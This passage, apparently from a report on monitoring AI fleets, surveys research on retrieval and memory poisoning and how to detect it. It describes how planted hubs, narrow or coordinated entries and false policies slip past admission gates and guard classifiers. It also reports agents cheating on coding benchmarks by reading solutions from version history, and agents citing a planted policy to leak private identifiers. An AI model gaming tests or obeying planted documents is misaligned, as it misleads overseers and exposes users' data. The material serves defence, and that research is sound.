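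On 29 May 2025, Google Cloud began installing code for a new check on customers' usage quotas, one region at a time. This staged rollout never tested the faulty section of the code, which ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, because none did during the rollout. According to Google's incident report, quoted by Willison (2025), someone inserted a policy with blank fields into the database on 12 June, and the system copied it to every region within seconds because quotas apply worldwide. The new code could not handle the blanks, so the quota-checking programs crashed, restarted and crashed again.

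TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025) reproduces a timeline in which the outage began at 10:49 Pacific time, about four minutes after the policy change. Google had also omitted a feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn new code on gradually. Google's report, as reproduced by the booking company Ventrata, concludes that a flag would have revealed the problem in staging. Engineers would have had to activate the new check on a small scale first. The two weeks without incident after the rollout had provided no evidence about whether the check worked.

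The third case involves a machine-learning system, though not a language model. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, uses a model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot (Cloudflare, 2025). The model reads a file that lists its input features. Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to its entire network so that the model can keep up with new kinds of bots. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions caused the query that generates the file to return duplicate rows. The file usually listed about 60 features, and the software could handle at most 200. The duplicates pushed the file over this limit, and the software that handles web traffic failed.

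Engineers had been introducing the permissions change gradually across the database cluster, which made the fault harder to recognise. Each time the query ran, it produced a bad file if it reached an updated part of the cluster and a good file if it reached an old part. Either file then went to the whole network, which failed, recovered and failed again. The team at first suspected an attack, especially since Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time. An automated test had detected the problem within about three minutes of the first errors, but the engineers needed almost three hours to identify the file as the cause, stop its distribution and restore an older version.

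The bad file crashed the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software. The older version, which some customers still used, kept running and gave every request a bot score of zero, which was wrong but looked plausible. Customers with rules that block bots would have turned away many genuine visitors, while customers who did not use the score noticed nothing. If the whole network had run the older version, the first sign of the error might have been complaints from website owners about missing visitors.

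Many AI fleets divide their safeguards in a similar way. A company may test a new model for weeks before releasing it, yet let changes to documents and shared prompts reach every site at once. Companies could also release changes to documents, prompts and shared memory in stages, but the Google case shows a limit of this remedy. A stage tests an entry only if someone asks a question that uses it, so a wrong filing deadline can sit in the first group of sites for months before a customer asks about it. Operators can get around this by writing test questions for each new entry. They also need a way to detect errors during a staged release, because a false answer looks much like a correct one and, unlike a crash, doesn't automatically signal that something has gone wrong.

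### Errors that never become cases

Each of these faults left a trace that people could search for or could not miss: an odd word, a ranking that its author knew to be false, the word "remember" in a link, or a network that stopped working. An outdated price or a slightly wrong dose leaves no comparable trace, so the public record is poor evidence of how common such errors are.

Public records could greatly understate how often bad entries cause plausible wrong answers rather than crashes. Suppose that in one year 10 bad entries cause crashes and 1,000 cause plausible wrong answers. If 90% of the crashes become public but only 1% of the wrong answers do, the record will contain 9 crashes and 10 wrong answers. A reader would conclude that the two are about equally common, although wrong answers are 100 times as common as crashes.

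Detection times have the same bias, because they exclude errors that nobody has found yet. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw its file, and OpenAI took months to find the reward signal at fault. Silent errors could typically go undetected for much longer than either of these.

Databases of AI incidents do not solve the problem, because they depend largely on press coverage. The OECD's monitor has an entry for Germain's experiment, in which the reporter planted a joke about hot dogs and then revealed it. The entry, *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog*, classifies the experiment as an incident in which harm occurred, on the grounds that the systems had repeated false claims. Both the classification and its explanation are AI-generated. An assistant that gave hundreds of customers the wrong refund period would be missing from the monitor unless someone had written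 about it.

Incentives also affect what becomes public. Cloudflare, CrowdStrike and Google had to explain outages their customers had already noticed. OpenAI published its account of the goblins when people were already joking about them online. A company that discovers a wrong document in its private knowledge base can correct it without telling anyone, and may be reluctant to admit how many answers the error affected. None of the cases above involves a private knowledge base or a memory shared by several agents, though the experiments suggest both are vulnerable.

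The published accounts also come mostly from the companies responsible. Arena's data support OpenAI's claim that the habit existed, but nobody outside the company has checked the audit of the reward signal. The engineering reports are more detailed, and their explanations fit the observable failures, though readers have to trust the operator about which safeguards existed beforehand.

Logs can fill some of these gaps because a reviewer can search them for errors that no user has complained about, as Peng and colleagues did with real coding sessions. An operator could check a random sample of its own fleet's answers against an independent source. This would give an actual error rate, including for answers that users had accepted without question, but it could miss a fault confined to a question that users rarely ask.

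## Tests of monitors on the shared store

A monitor on the store examines the entries themselves, so it can flag an entry before anyone asks a question whose answer that entry would corrupt. Some monitors measure how often searches return an entry, and others examine its text.

### Counting how often an entry appears

A hub detector automates the count from the help-centre example and flags items that appear in the results far more often than the rest. The detector that Habler and colleagues released in February 2026 ran 10,000 queries per scan and retrieved 20 items for each (k = 20). Half the queries were random items from the store, and half were the centres of clusters of similar items, which helped the sample cover every subject. In a store of 5,000 items, the average item fills 40 of the 200,000 places in the results, while an item that appears for 20% of queries fills 2,000.

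A few extreme hubs would pull up the mean and make themselves look less unusual, so the detector compares items with the median instead. Apart from a constant factor, an item's score is

z = (h − m) / MAD

where h is how often the item appears, with extra weight for high ranks, m is the median for all items, and MAD is the median distance from m. The detector also measures whether an item appears for many unrelated subjects. In one test, this second measure raised the share of planted hubs it found by 10 to 20 percentage points.

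Habler and colleagues planted 10 hubs in each of two collections of about 5,000 images, one of food and one of everyday scenes. The 10 highest-scoring items (0.2%) included 9 of the 10 hubs, and the top 20 included all 10 hubs along with 10 harmless items. In a collection of about 5,000 financial texts, the five highest-scoring items were the five planted hubs. The researchers optimised the hubs' embeddings directly, which an attacker who can only write text cannot do, so real hubs may stand out less.

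The researchers also scanned a million ordinary web passages to estimate the false alarm rate. No passage scored above 10, while the planted hubs had scored 13 to 17, so a threshold of 10 would have raised no false alarms. But the planted hubs' scores came from the small collections, and a hub among a million passages might not score as high. If the scan again used 10,000 queries, at least 80% of the passages never appeared in any result, so the scan revealed almost nothing about them.

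Harmless hubs can also keep planted ones off a short list by outranking them. When the researchers mixed 15 harmless general hubs with 10 planted hubs that each targeted one subject, none of the planted hubs made the top 10. On average, a planted hub outscored 99.5% of the other items, but in a store of 5,000 that leaves about 25 items ahead of it. A scan that used only queries on the targeted subject found all the planted hubs.

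### Checking entries on admission

A document that someone adds just after a scan can do harm until the next one. With weekly scans, that gap averages three and a half days. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, close it by testing each document before searches can return it. Their gate keeps a fixed set of M *sentinel queries* and notes the similarity τⱼ of the tenth-ranked result for each sentinel qⱼ. A new document d would enter the top ten for that query if its own similarity were higher. Its score is the share of sentinels for which this happens:

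h(d) = (number of sentinels with s(d, qⱼ) > τⱼ) / M

The gate holds a document for review if h(d) reaches a threshold that about 1% of ordinary documents exceed. In the main test, with 100,000 documents and 5,571 sentinels, that threshold was 0.0007, or about four sentinels. The check increased document processing time by about 3%.

The outdated tax document from the earlier example appears for 1.8% of queries (0.02 × 0.9). If the sentinels resemble the fleet's real queries, the document would appear for about 100 sentinels, and the gate would hold it. The gate would also hold a correct tax document that appeared equally often. The score measures only how widely searches would return a document, so a reviewer still has to check the date.

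The gate flagged only 1.1% of general documents such as definitions and overviews, about the same as its 1.2% rate for randomly chosen documents. This is probably because a glossary covers many subjects, but a more specific page usually outranks it on each. The gate flagged 86% of natural hubs, defined as the 1% of documents that searches returned most often, so these hubs account for roughly 70% of the false alarms.

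Pathak and Sharma conclude that the score cannot separate natural hubs from planted ones, and that reviewers need to know where a document came from. Their figures suggest that this limitation applies mainly to the narrower planted hubs. A typical natural hub entered the top ten for 0.11% of sentinels, and 99% of natural hubs entered it for no more than 0.29%. A planted hub that appeared for 59% of the queries on its target subject reached 6.6% of all sentinels. A second, higher threshold could therefore pick out the most blatant attacks. Natural hubs are still worth reviewing, because an honest mistake in one of them affects many answers.

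### Do topic-specific thresholds help?

A planted document might appear often for medical questions but too rarely overall to exceed a general threshold. Pathak and Sharma therefore compared their gate with a version that had separate thresholds for 500 topics. In the main comparison, the topic-specific version caught no additional hubs with any of five embedding models, or in a second collection of general web text. Over five runs, it caught an average of 1.8 percentage points more hubs, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers turned the hubs into text, the general threshold caught 91% on average and the topic-specific thresholds caught 85%.

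They argue that this happens because embeddings tend to point in a common direction. A document close to many queries on one subject is also closer to queries in general, so it stands out in both counts. This seems to conflict with the scan by Habler and colleagues, which found hubs only when limited to one subject. A likely reason is that the scan listed only 10 documents, so harmless hubs could fill the list, while any number of documents can exceed a threshold. Pathak and Sharma also found an exception in a tightly focused collection of COVID research, where a planted hub could escape both versions of the gate, though they had only 50 queries for that collection.

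### What happens while a document waits

Checks take time, so documents can queue. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways to handle the wait, using 600 newsgroup posts and a deliberately overloaded checker.

| Policy | Retrievals of planted text (median) |
|---|---|
| No check | 49 |
| Visible while waiting for the check | 34 |
| Visible for one second, then hidden until the check is complete | 7 |
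| Hidden until the check is complete | 0 |

Under the last policy, clean documents took 6.3 seconds to appear. Under the one-second limit, they appeared within 3 milliseconds, but the checker did not reach any of them in time, so they all then disappeared, typically for about five seconds. These waits could become hours or days if a person does the checking. That may be acceptable for a new policy document, but delaying a correction keeps the old error in use, so operators may want to check corrections first.

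A time limit also does nothing about documents that the checker wrongly approves. Xu and colleagues tuned a detector to one style of planted passage. It caught 125 of 128 passages in that style but only 4 of 64 in another. It also rejected 65 of 320 clean passages.

### Narrow entries look ordinary

In August 2026, Pathak and Sharma, in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, examined what their own gate misses. For 50.6% of 10,200 queries, a single document aimed at that query would pass the gate and rank among the top results. Each document targets only one query, so one document could not corrupt half of them. The share of vulnerable queries was 60.9% among unusual queries and 38.4% among more typical ones. In a second collection, of general web text, it was 89.9% overall.

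The gate misses these documents because few sentinels lie near an unusual query. A document aimed at such a query therefore scores like any other specialist page.

The June experiments show the same trade-off for planted hubs aimed at a topic:

| Target-topic queries for which the hub appeared | All sentinel queries for which it appeared | Hubs caught by the general threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 21.1% | 100% |
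| 59% | 6.6% | 100% |
| 25% | 1.1% | 92.5% |
| 7% | Less than 0.1% | 35.5% |

An entry that appears for many queries is easy to detect, so one that escapes detection usually affects few. With a threshold of about four sentinels in 5,571, an entry that passes should appear for no more than roughly 0.07% of queries, or about 70 a day in a fleet that answers 100,000 queries a day. The true share could be somewhat higher, depending on which sentinels happened to be chosen.

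### When narrow reach is no comfort

A hub detector measures only how often an entry appears, but the entry's expected harm is its reach multiplied by the average damage per wrong answer. Seventy wrong opening times a day are a nuisance, while one wrong drug dose could kill someone. If one query in 100,000 concerns the dose for a rare condition, a random set of 5,571 sentinels has only about a 5% chance of including one, and a single match would not trigger the gate. Adding sentinels about the condition would not solve the problem, because a correct page would match them too. For questions like this, operators need to check the answer against an independent source or have a second expert approve the document.

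Reach can also change over time. If everyone asks about a tax deadline on the same day, sentinels that the operator collected in other weeks will make the document about that deadline look harmless. Sentinels drawn from a whole year of queries would give a better estimate.

Many narrow entries can also add up. Suppose a faulty import puts the wrong currency on 1,000 product pages, each of which appears for 0.01% of queries. No single page stands out, but if the pages appear for different queries, together they affect 10% of all queries. An operator could detect this by adding up the counts for all documents from the same upload.

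Attackers can also coordinate entries. In the August tests, ten documents that each passed the gate filled the top ten places for a targeted query, and the model repeated their planted claim for 88% of targets. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested a coordinated set of documents on one topic in a store of two million. The attack succeeded up to 31% of the time, and existing defences did not effectively stop it.

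Pathak and Sharma also proved a limit on every admission check that uses only the new documents' embeddings and the sentinels:

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV

TV, the total variation distance, measures how much groups of planted documents differ from legitimate uploads in the data available to the check. It is 1 if the two never overlap and 0 if they look identical, in which case any check must flag both at the same rate. The proof covers all such checks, but researchers have to measure how close TV is to 0. The best classifier they could train caught 4.2% of planted groups and flagged 3.8% of comparable legitimate uploads.

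That comparison is hard because the researchers artificially placed the legitimate uploads in parts of the embedding space that few sentinels cover. When legitimate documents stayed where they naturally fell, the classifier separated them from the planted groups perfectly. How much the limit matters in practice therefore depends on how often real specialist uploads resemble the artificially placed ones.

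A monitor that also uses retrieval data did much better. It flags queries that return mostly new documents that hardly any other query returns. In a test with 300 targeted queries and 300 legitimate uploads, it caught every attack with a 1% false-alarm rate. It is less reliable for popular questions and covers only recent additions. It can detect an attack only after someone asks the targeted question, so at least one user may receive a wrong answer.

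### Searching for near-copies

Another way to find coordinated entries is to look for documents that resemble each other unusually closely. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, link each document to its ten nearest neighbours and keep only links whose similarity exceeds

τ = μ + 2.5σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the links' similarities. They then flag every group of at least three documents that are all linked to each other. On HotpotQA, removing the flagged documents reduced the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 97% to 6%.

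The method wrongly flagged just under 2% of genuine documents on average. On HotpotQA the rate was 4%, or about 209,000 of 5.2 million documents. Removing them did little harm on ordinary questions, because other documents contained the same information. But the search found only 85% of relevant documents, down from 93.8%, for questions about documents that at least one of three tested detectors had wrongly flagged. Company stores often contain many versions of the same form or contract, so automatic deletion would be risky there.

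The method is designed in a way that prevents it from detecting one or two planted documents. In a test on financial questions, attackers succeeded 42% of the time with five documents and 29% of the time with two. A single false document aimed at one question can escape both this method and a hub detector.

### Judging an entry by its text

Agent memory is even harder to screen, because each record is short and often personal. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a content filter let through all 360 false memories in the test. The paper explains that telling a false statement from a true one generally requires evidence outside the text. A filter for odd wording does not solve this. According to *MemPoison* (2026), harmless work records often look unusual to such a filter, while planted ones read naturally.

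A record's source can be a better sign of poisoning than its content. In a test of clean-up methods for poisoned memory, *memorywire* (2026) reports a score of 0.64 out of 1 for deleting everything from untrusted sources, compared with 0.036 for content detectors. The tool's developer created the benchmark. No automatic method could remove an instruction planted in an otherwise genuine record without losing the genuine part.

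Monitors can also raise false alarms. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector that looks for agents that recall a memory and then send a message. It raised false alarms in 52% to 58% of harmless sessions with stored facts, because ordinary tasks, such as looking up a deadline and emailing the team, follow the same pattern. Even a low false-alarm rate can affect many questions when an agent retrieves several memories for each one. In *The Price of Safety* (2026), one filter dropped only 2.2% of the harmless memories it judged, but 14.9% of questions lost at least one. In a sample of 50 dropped memories, at least 26 were relevant to the question.

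Other documents in the store can supply some of the missing evidence. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a single fact and searches the rest of Wikipedia for anything that contradicts it. In one case, an article says a French nobleman received his title in 1515, while a table elsewhere dates it 23 years earlier. This method can find honest mistakes, and it works equally well for pages that searches rarely return.

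The system flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and people confirmed contradictions in 23 of those, or 3.3% of the 700. The true rate is probably higher, because the system can miss contradictions. It is not accurate enough to work alone. Given one contradicted fact and one consistent fact, it ranks the contradicted one as more suspicious about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was more useful as an aid to people. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more contradictions with it than without it in the same amount of time.

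A contradiction between two statements shows that at least one is wrong, but someone still has to find out which. If a wrong price appears on only one page, there is no contradiction to find.

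## Detecting a shared cause from errors at many sites

A wrong price that checks of the reference store can't find may still show up in the fleet's answers. However, each site gives so few of these wrong answers that they can't be told apart from its ordinary mistakes.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 sites, each site answers 200 queries a day, and 2% of answers are wrong for unrelated reasons. Each site then averages 4 errors a day, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 2. If a corrupted entry raises the error rate to 2.2%, the average rises to 4.4 errors. That increase is only 0.2 standard deviations, so nobody at the site could tell it from chance.

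Across the fleet, the daily error count rises from 4,000 to 4,400. The count's standard deviation is about 63, so the rise is more than six standard deviations, far more than chance would plausibly produce. Pooling the sites' counts makes the rise easier to detect because the extra errors grow in proportion to the number of sites, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number.

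This assumes that someone recognises every wrong answer. If users report only 1% of errors, the pooled count is 40 reports on a normal day and 44 with the corrupted entry. The daily count has a standard deviation of about 6.3, so the signal falls to 0.6 standard deviations and is again too small to detect.

### Grouping reports by document

An operator that logs which documents the search returned for each query can count the reports for each document separately. Suppose the search returns the corrupted document for 600 queries a day, and the document causes 400 wrong answers. A sound document returned equally often would be involved in 12 errors and receive about 0.12 reports, while the corrupted one receives about 4. These same four reports were lost in the pooled count because it included a background of 40 others. OpenAI's breakdown of goblin mentions by personality worked for the same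 reason.

Documents that often appear in the same search results will collect some of the same reports, so this method produces a list of suspects.

The operator also has to allow for the number of documents. With 0.12 expected reports a day, a sound document receives three or more on about one day in 3,800. If 1,000 documents are used this much, an alarm set at three reports would go off falsely about every four days, and one set at four would do so about every four months.

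The usual remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the acceptable probability of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the daily chance of any false alarm below 1%, the operator needs a threshold of four reports for a store of 1,000 documents and six for a store of 100,000. The corrupted document has a 59% chance of reaching four reports on a given day and a 23% chance of reaching six, so detection may take several days in a large store.

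Detection takes even longer if people rarely use the document or rarely notice its errors. If users report only one in 1,000 of the wrong answers it causes, four reports take about ten days to arrive.

### When error rates rise and fall together

Pooling works well only if ordinary errors at different sites are independent. A product launch or the start of tax season can make questions harder everywhere at once. Suppose such events make the fleet's error rate vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The pooled daily count then has a standard deviation of about 405 errors instead of 63, so the corrupted entry's 400 extra errors amount to only about one standard deviation. By the earlier variance formula, a correlation of just 0.04 between sites has this effect, and adding more sites would not help.

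Comparing documents with each other avoids part of the problem. If all error rates double, the number of reports doubles too, but each document's share of the reports stays the same.

Another option is to let the definition of normal move with the fleet. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this in a simulation of five agents that learned from each other while some of the correct answers changed. A *control chart* raises an alarm when a measurement falls outside

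μ ± kσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over a reference period, and k sets how sensitive the chart is. With a fixed reference period, the chart repeatedly raised alarms about ordinary learning. With a moving one that covered the latest 200 steps, most of these false alarms disappeared.

The researchers then made one agent replace up to 75% of its answers with a planted phrase. The moving chart caught the change when it happened over 10 steps. When it happened over 800, the chart's limits shifted along with it and the chart mostly missed it, while the other agents' accuracy steadily declined. A false document usually takes effect as soon as the search index updates, so a moving chart has a reasonable chance of catching it. Errors that build up in agents' memories or pass from agent to agent may grow too slowly for the chart to detect.

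### Adding up weak evidence

A small rise that looks like chance on any one day can become clear over several weeks. The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the excess:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the count on day t, and k lies between the normal level and the level the operator wants to detect. An alarm goes off when S_t exceeds a threshold h. S_t cannot fall below zero, so a long quiet period does not delay the response to a later rise.

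For the pooled reports, which rise from 40 to 44 a day, k would be 42. The total tends to fall by 2 each normal day until it reaches zero, then grows by an average of 2 a day after the corrupted entry arrives. A threshold of 36 detects the entry after about two and a half weeks and causes roughly one false alarm a year, if the fleet's error rate is otherwise stable. A lower threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms.

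Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that operators should use sequential statistical methods on deployed language models, partly because the material the models retrieve keeps changing. She credits the statistician E. S. Page, who wrote about these methods in 1954. The article includes no experiment to support the argument.

Some researchers have applied these methods within a single answer or conversation. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) reports that a CUSUM detector detected the start of invented content after 11 to 13 tokens, compared with 31 for a simpler detector, counting only the cases it caught. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies CUSUM and four other detectors to conversations, and counts an alarm as an early warning only if it comes before the alarm from a direct measure of accuracy.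 A fleet operator could apply the same test, since a monitor that raises an alarm only after users have complained adds little.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, tested change detection on records from a real AI deployment. They used clinical notes that an AI system had drafted for a rheumatology department, along with the doctors' edits, from the 60 days before and after a known model update. Their monitor does not need a fixed list of things to watch. It keeps guessing how new notes differ from old ones and bets on each guess:

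M_t = (1 + M_(t−1)) (1 + λ r_t)

M is the accumulated winnings, and λ is the size of the bet. The return r_t is positive if the next note shows the guessed difference more strongly than the average of 30 notes from before monitoring began. An alarm goes off when M reaches 1/α. With enough of these earlier notes, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α observations.

The adaptive monitors detected the update much faster than monitors that always looked for the same kind of difference. But the change was largely an improvement. Many of the doctors said the notes were better organised and contained less unnecessary information. Someone must therefore judge, after an alarm, whether the change did harm. The study also followed only one stream of notes, so it did not test whether pooling data from many sites would reveal a change that each site misses on its own.

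### Staged release and trial queries

An operator can also look for errors before an entry reaches the whole fleet. If a new entry corrupts a share d of answers, the chance that n random trial queries produce at least one such error is

1 − (1 − d)^n

For d = 0.002 and n = 1,000, this is 86%. About 1,500 queries would raise it to 95%.

Someone still has to recognise the error. With a baseline error rate of 2%, 1,000 queries produce about 20 ordinary errors, and two more from a corrupted entry would not stand out. Running each query with and without the new entry lets reviewers concentrate on the answers that changed. Some will have changed by chance, because a model's wording, or even its conclusion, can vary between runs.

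A trial cannot detect a corrupted entry if it contains no query of the affected kind. Writing queries specifically for the new entry avoids this problem and requires far fewer of them. In the fleet example, the document corrupts two thirds of the answers for which the search returns it, so three queries that retrieve it have a 96% chance of producing at least one wrong answer. This is a higher chance than 1,000 random queries provide.

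Staged release also creates a comparison group. Suppose the operator first gives the document to 100 of the 1,000 sites. A general rise in errors should affect both groups similarly, so it largely cancels out of the difference between them. If the operator can recognise every error, the difference reaches 1.9 standard deviations after a day and about 5 after a week. If users report only 1% of errors, the difference is only 0.5 standard deviations after a week, and the operator would again have to group reports by document.

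*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends closer monitoring early in deployment. It suggests automatic alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls and repeated failed steps, regular expert inspection of sample runs, and a structured way for users to report failures. The alerts could reveal an agent struggling with an outdated tool description, but not one that confidently repeats a wrong date.

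### A tested method for grouped reports

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a running test for deciding when one group accounts for too many reports. They designed it to find groups of people whom a system harms unusually often, but the groups could equally be queries that retrieved the same document. The test compares a group's share of reports, μ, with its known share of use, μ₀, and flags the group if there is strong evidence that

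μ > β μ₀

where β sets how large an excess matters. In the fleet example, the corrupted document appears in 0.3% of queries but about 9% of reports.

In one version of the test, each group has a score that changes with every report. A report from the group adds ln(1 + λ(1 − βμ₀)), and a report from outside it adds ln(1 − λβμ₀), which is negative. The software adjusts λ between 0 and 1 as reports arrive. It flags a group when the score reaches

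ln(number of groups / α)

The probability of ever wrongly flagging any group is then at most α, however long the test runs. The threshold grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so testing many groups raises it little. With α = 0.1, the threshold is 5.7 for 29 groups and 13.8 for 100,000.

Dai and her coauthors tried the method on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. Each version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the version and on β. With β = 2, the test would have raised the alarm between late February and late March 2021. Later studies confirmed that young men were most at risk. However, the researchers used only reports that mentioned myocarditis, so the test did not have to identify the side effect.

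The method also depends on how readily people report different errors. If a group's errors are reported at most 1.25 times as readily as average and the group has at least 1.75 times its expected share of reports, its true error rate is at least 1.4 times the average. Reporting rates could differ by much more than that between documents. Customers will probably complain about prices that are too high more often than about prices that are too low, and few will notice a slightly wrong dose.

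A follow-up paper, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026), proposes collecting and analysing reports about AI systems in this way. Its authors know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. In a similar case that the paper discusses, a hospital system collected clinicians' comments on AI-drafted notes, and researchers later grouped the comments to look for repeated errors that could endanger patients.

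The paper also shows why collecting reports isn't enough. The US consumer finance regulator passes complaints to the banks concerned, which must respond to each one. Outside researchers have found wider problems by analysing the complaints together. An AI company that fixes each wrong answer separately could similarly miss the document that caused many of them. Reports may also be biased, because some people submit them to manipulate the system and others don't know they can report errors.

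### Comparing groups of agent runs

Agents leave detailed records of their actions, so an operator can look for unusual behaviour before anyone complains. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, built a tool that finds actions more common in one group of runs than in others. A language model summarises each action without project-specific details, and an embedding model turns the summaries into vectors. The software then places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, where similar actions lie close together. For each point p, it calculates

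Δ(p) = density of actions in one group − average density in the other groups

Reviewers start with actions from areas where this difference is large and decide for themselves whether the behaviour is a problem.

The researchers used the tool on more than 63,000 actions from three sets of programming tests in which agents had cheated. The table shows the average number of actions a reviewer had to inspect to find the first confirmed case.

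| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Same tool without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The tool revealed that agents in Commit0 could look up the original solution in the project's version history, a fault that nobody had reported. After the organisers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50% to 18.8%, and four other models also lost points. A language-model judge might have missed the same trick. Claude Opus 4.6 classified an agent's search of the history in SWE-bench as a routine step until Zhong and colleagues told it about the loophole.

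The comparison works less well if every group has the same fault. In a fleet, two customers' assistants that read the same false document may behave equally badly. An operator should instead compare runs that retrieved a document with similar runs that did not, or runs from before and after a change. Rare faults may also produce too few actions to form a visible cluster. The tests used known collections of benchmark runs, so they do not show how many false leads a reviewer would face in a live fleet.

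*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that groups similar steps from millions of agent actions without having a language model read each run. Engineers can therefore see when thousands of independent runs contain the same unnecessary step. They can also search the full text and, once they understand a fault, write a check that looks for it in future runs. The system's categories can become outdated as agents change, and it currently needs modification to support multi-agent systems.

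### When every run has the same fault

Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, tested monitoring across runs on an AI system that checks company accounts. They created documents for 120 fictional companies and added one error, such as a wrong total, to a second set of documents for 100 of them. This gave 220 runs. The cross-run monitors compared each run with the rest:

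z = (run's value − mean of the other runs) / standard deviation of the other runs

One of the values was how completely the system had extracted data from the documents. The monitor flagged runs that scored more than two standard deviations below the others on this measure.

The cross-run monitors raised alarms on 41% of runs, but the alarms did not distinguish runs with added errors from clean ones. The system treated every document as an invoice and gave its cross-checking step no related documents to compare. These more basic faults masked the added errors.

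Comparing runs with each other is a poor way to find a fault they all share, because the fault also shifts their average. A simple rule that checked whether the extracted data had a basis in the documents did find the invoice problem, raising about 46 alarms in every run. Similarly, a fleet needs some checks against an independent source. Boston and colleagues used one unfinished system and artificial data, so their results are weak evidence of detection rates in production.

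### What AI companies have found in production

Operators can detect a failure within minutes when it produces error messages. At 17:23 UTC on 16 June 2026, requests to Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models began to fail, and the failure rate reached about 10%. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), the company was investigating by 17:29.

Poor answers can take much longer to explain. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) says the company spent about a month investigating complaints that Claude's answers had become worse for some users. It traced them to three separate changes: one to the default amount of reasoning, one to the system prompt to make answers shorter, and one to caching that made the system drop earlier reasoning. It had fixed all three by 20 April. The system prompt was a reference entry that many sessions shared.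 The problems affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API, which developers use to access the models directly. A difference like this can narrow the search to something only the affected products share.

In a similar case, three separate infrastructure bugs reduced the quality of Claude's responses in August and September 2025. One of them sent some requests to the wrong servers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the decline at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) shows that the company had identified the causes by 12 September. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems.

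Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes two of the company's reasons why a decline in Claude's performance was hard to detect. The company's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. Grouping reports by retrieved document could reduce this conflict between privacy and monitoring, because an operator can log document identifiers and count the reports for each without opening the conversations. Staff may still need to read a few conversations to find out what went wrong.

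## Tracing errors to one entry and removing it

Grouped reports can identify a few documents that were repeatedly used in wrong answers. An operator still has to find out which of them causes the errors, if any does, because the fault may lie in the model. A wrong diagnosis wastes effort and leaves the fault in place, since the operator will either retrain the model while a bad document stays in the store or delete documents when the problem is in the weights.

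### One false policy in a store that three agents share

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built a working version of the reporting system at their hypothetical company, the one that retrained its model in vain. One agent retrieves policies, another summarises the obligations in them, and a third writes the report. All three search the same store of 90 genuine documents, and each search returns three documents. After every session, the software writes the agents' outputs back into the store.

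The researchers tested 70 false policies, 50 on finance and 20 on health records, one at a time. Each encourages agents to include an identifier, such as a customer or patient number, that privacy rules keep out of such reports. Some cite real regulations and name the identifier, while others only describe a procedure that implies it. Adding the policy led to more violations in 65 cases. In those cases, the share of the three agents' outputs containing the identifier rose by an average of 69 percentage points with the main model, gpt-oss-20b, and by 51 to 64 points with four others. In the other five, gpt-oss-20b included the identifier just as often without the policy.

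The team then simulated 20 sessions with four models and 14 policies that had already shown a strong effect. By session 5, the share of outputs without a violation had dropped to 19% of its starting level, and it was no higher at session 20. In runs without a false policy, that share rose slightly.

A plain text search found the forbidden identifier in 19% of outputs, but a language-model judge counted 88%. Ahad and colleagues explain that many outputs convey the identifier without naming it. Most of the measured harm therefore depends on one model's judgement.

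Four content classifiers checked the policies on upload and on retrieval, then the final output. Granite Guardian and AprielGuard flagged nothing, even though AprielGuard's developers had trained it to recognise memory poisoning. LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20% of the final outputs, and WildGuard flagged 30% of them and 14% of the policies on upload. Both flagged more than the paper's summary suggests. The official tone of the policies explains only part of these misses. When the researchers cut five policies down to blunt orders, AprielGuard and Granite Guardian each still missed four.

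The agents' reasoning, which the classifiers did not see, was more revealing. In 59 of the 65 cases, gpt-oss-20b cited the false policy as its authority before complying. An operator who keeps the reasoning can search it for the documents it mentions as an easy first step.

### How often did the tools blame the model?

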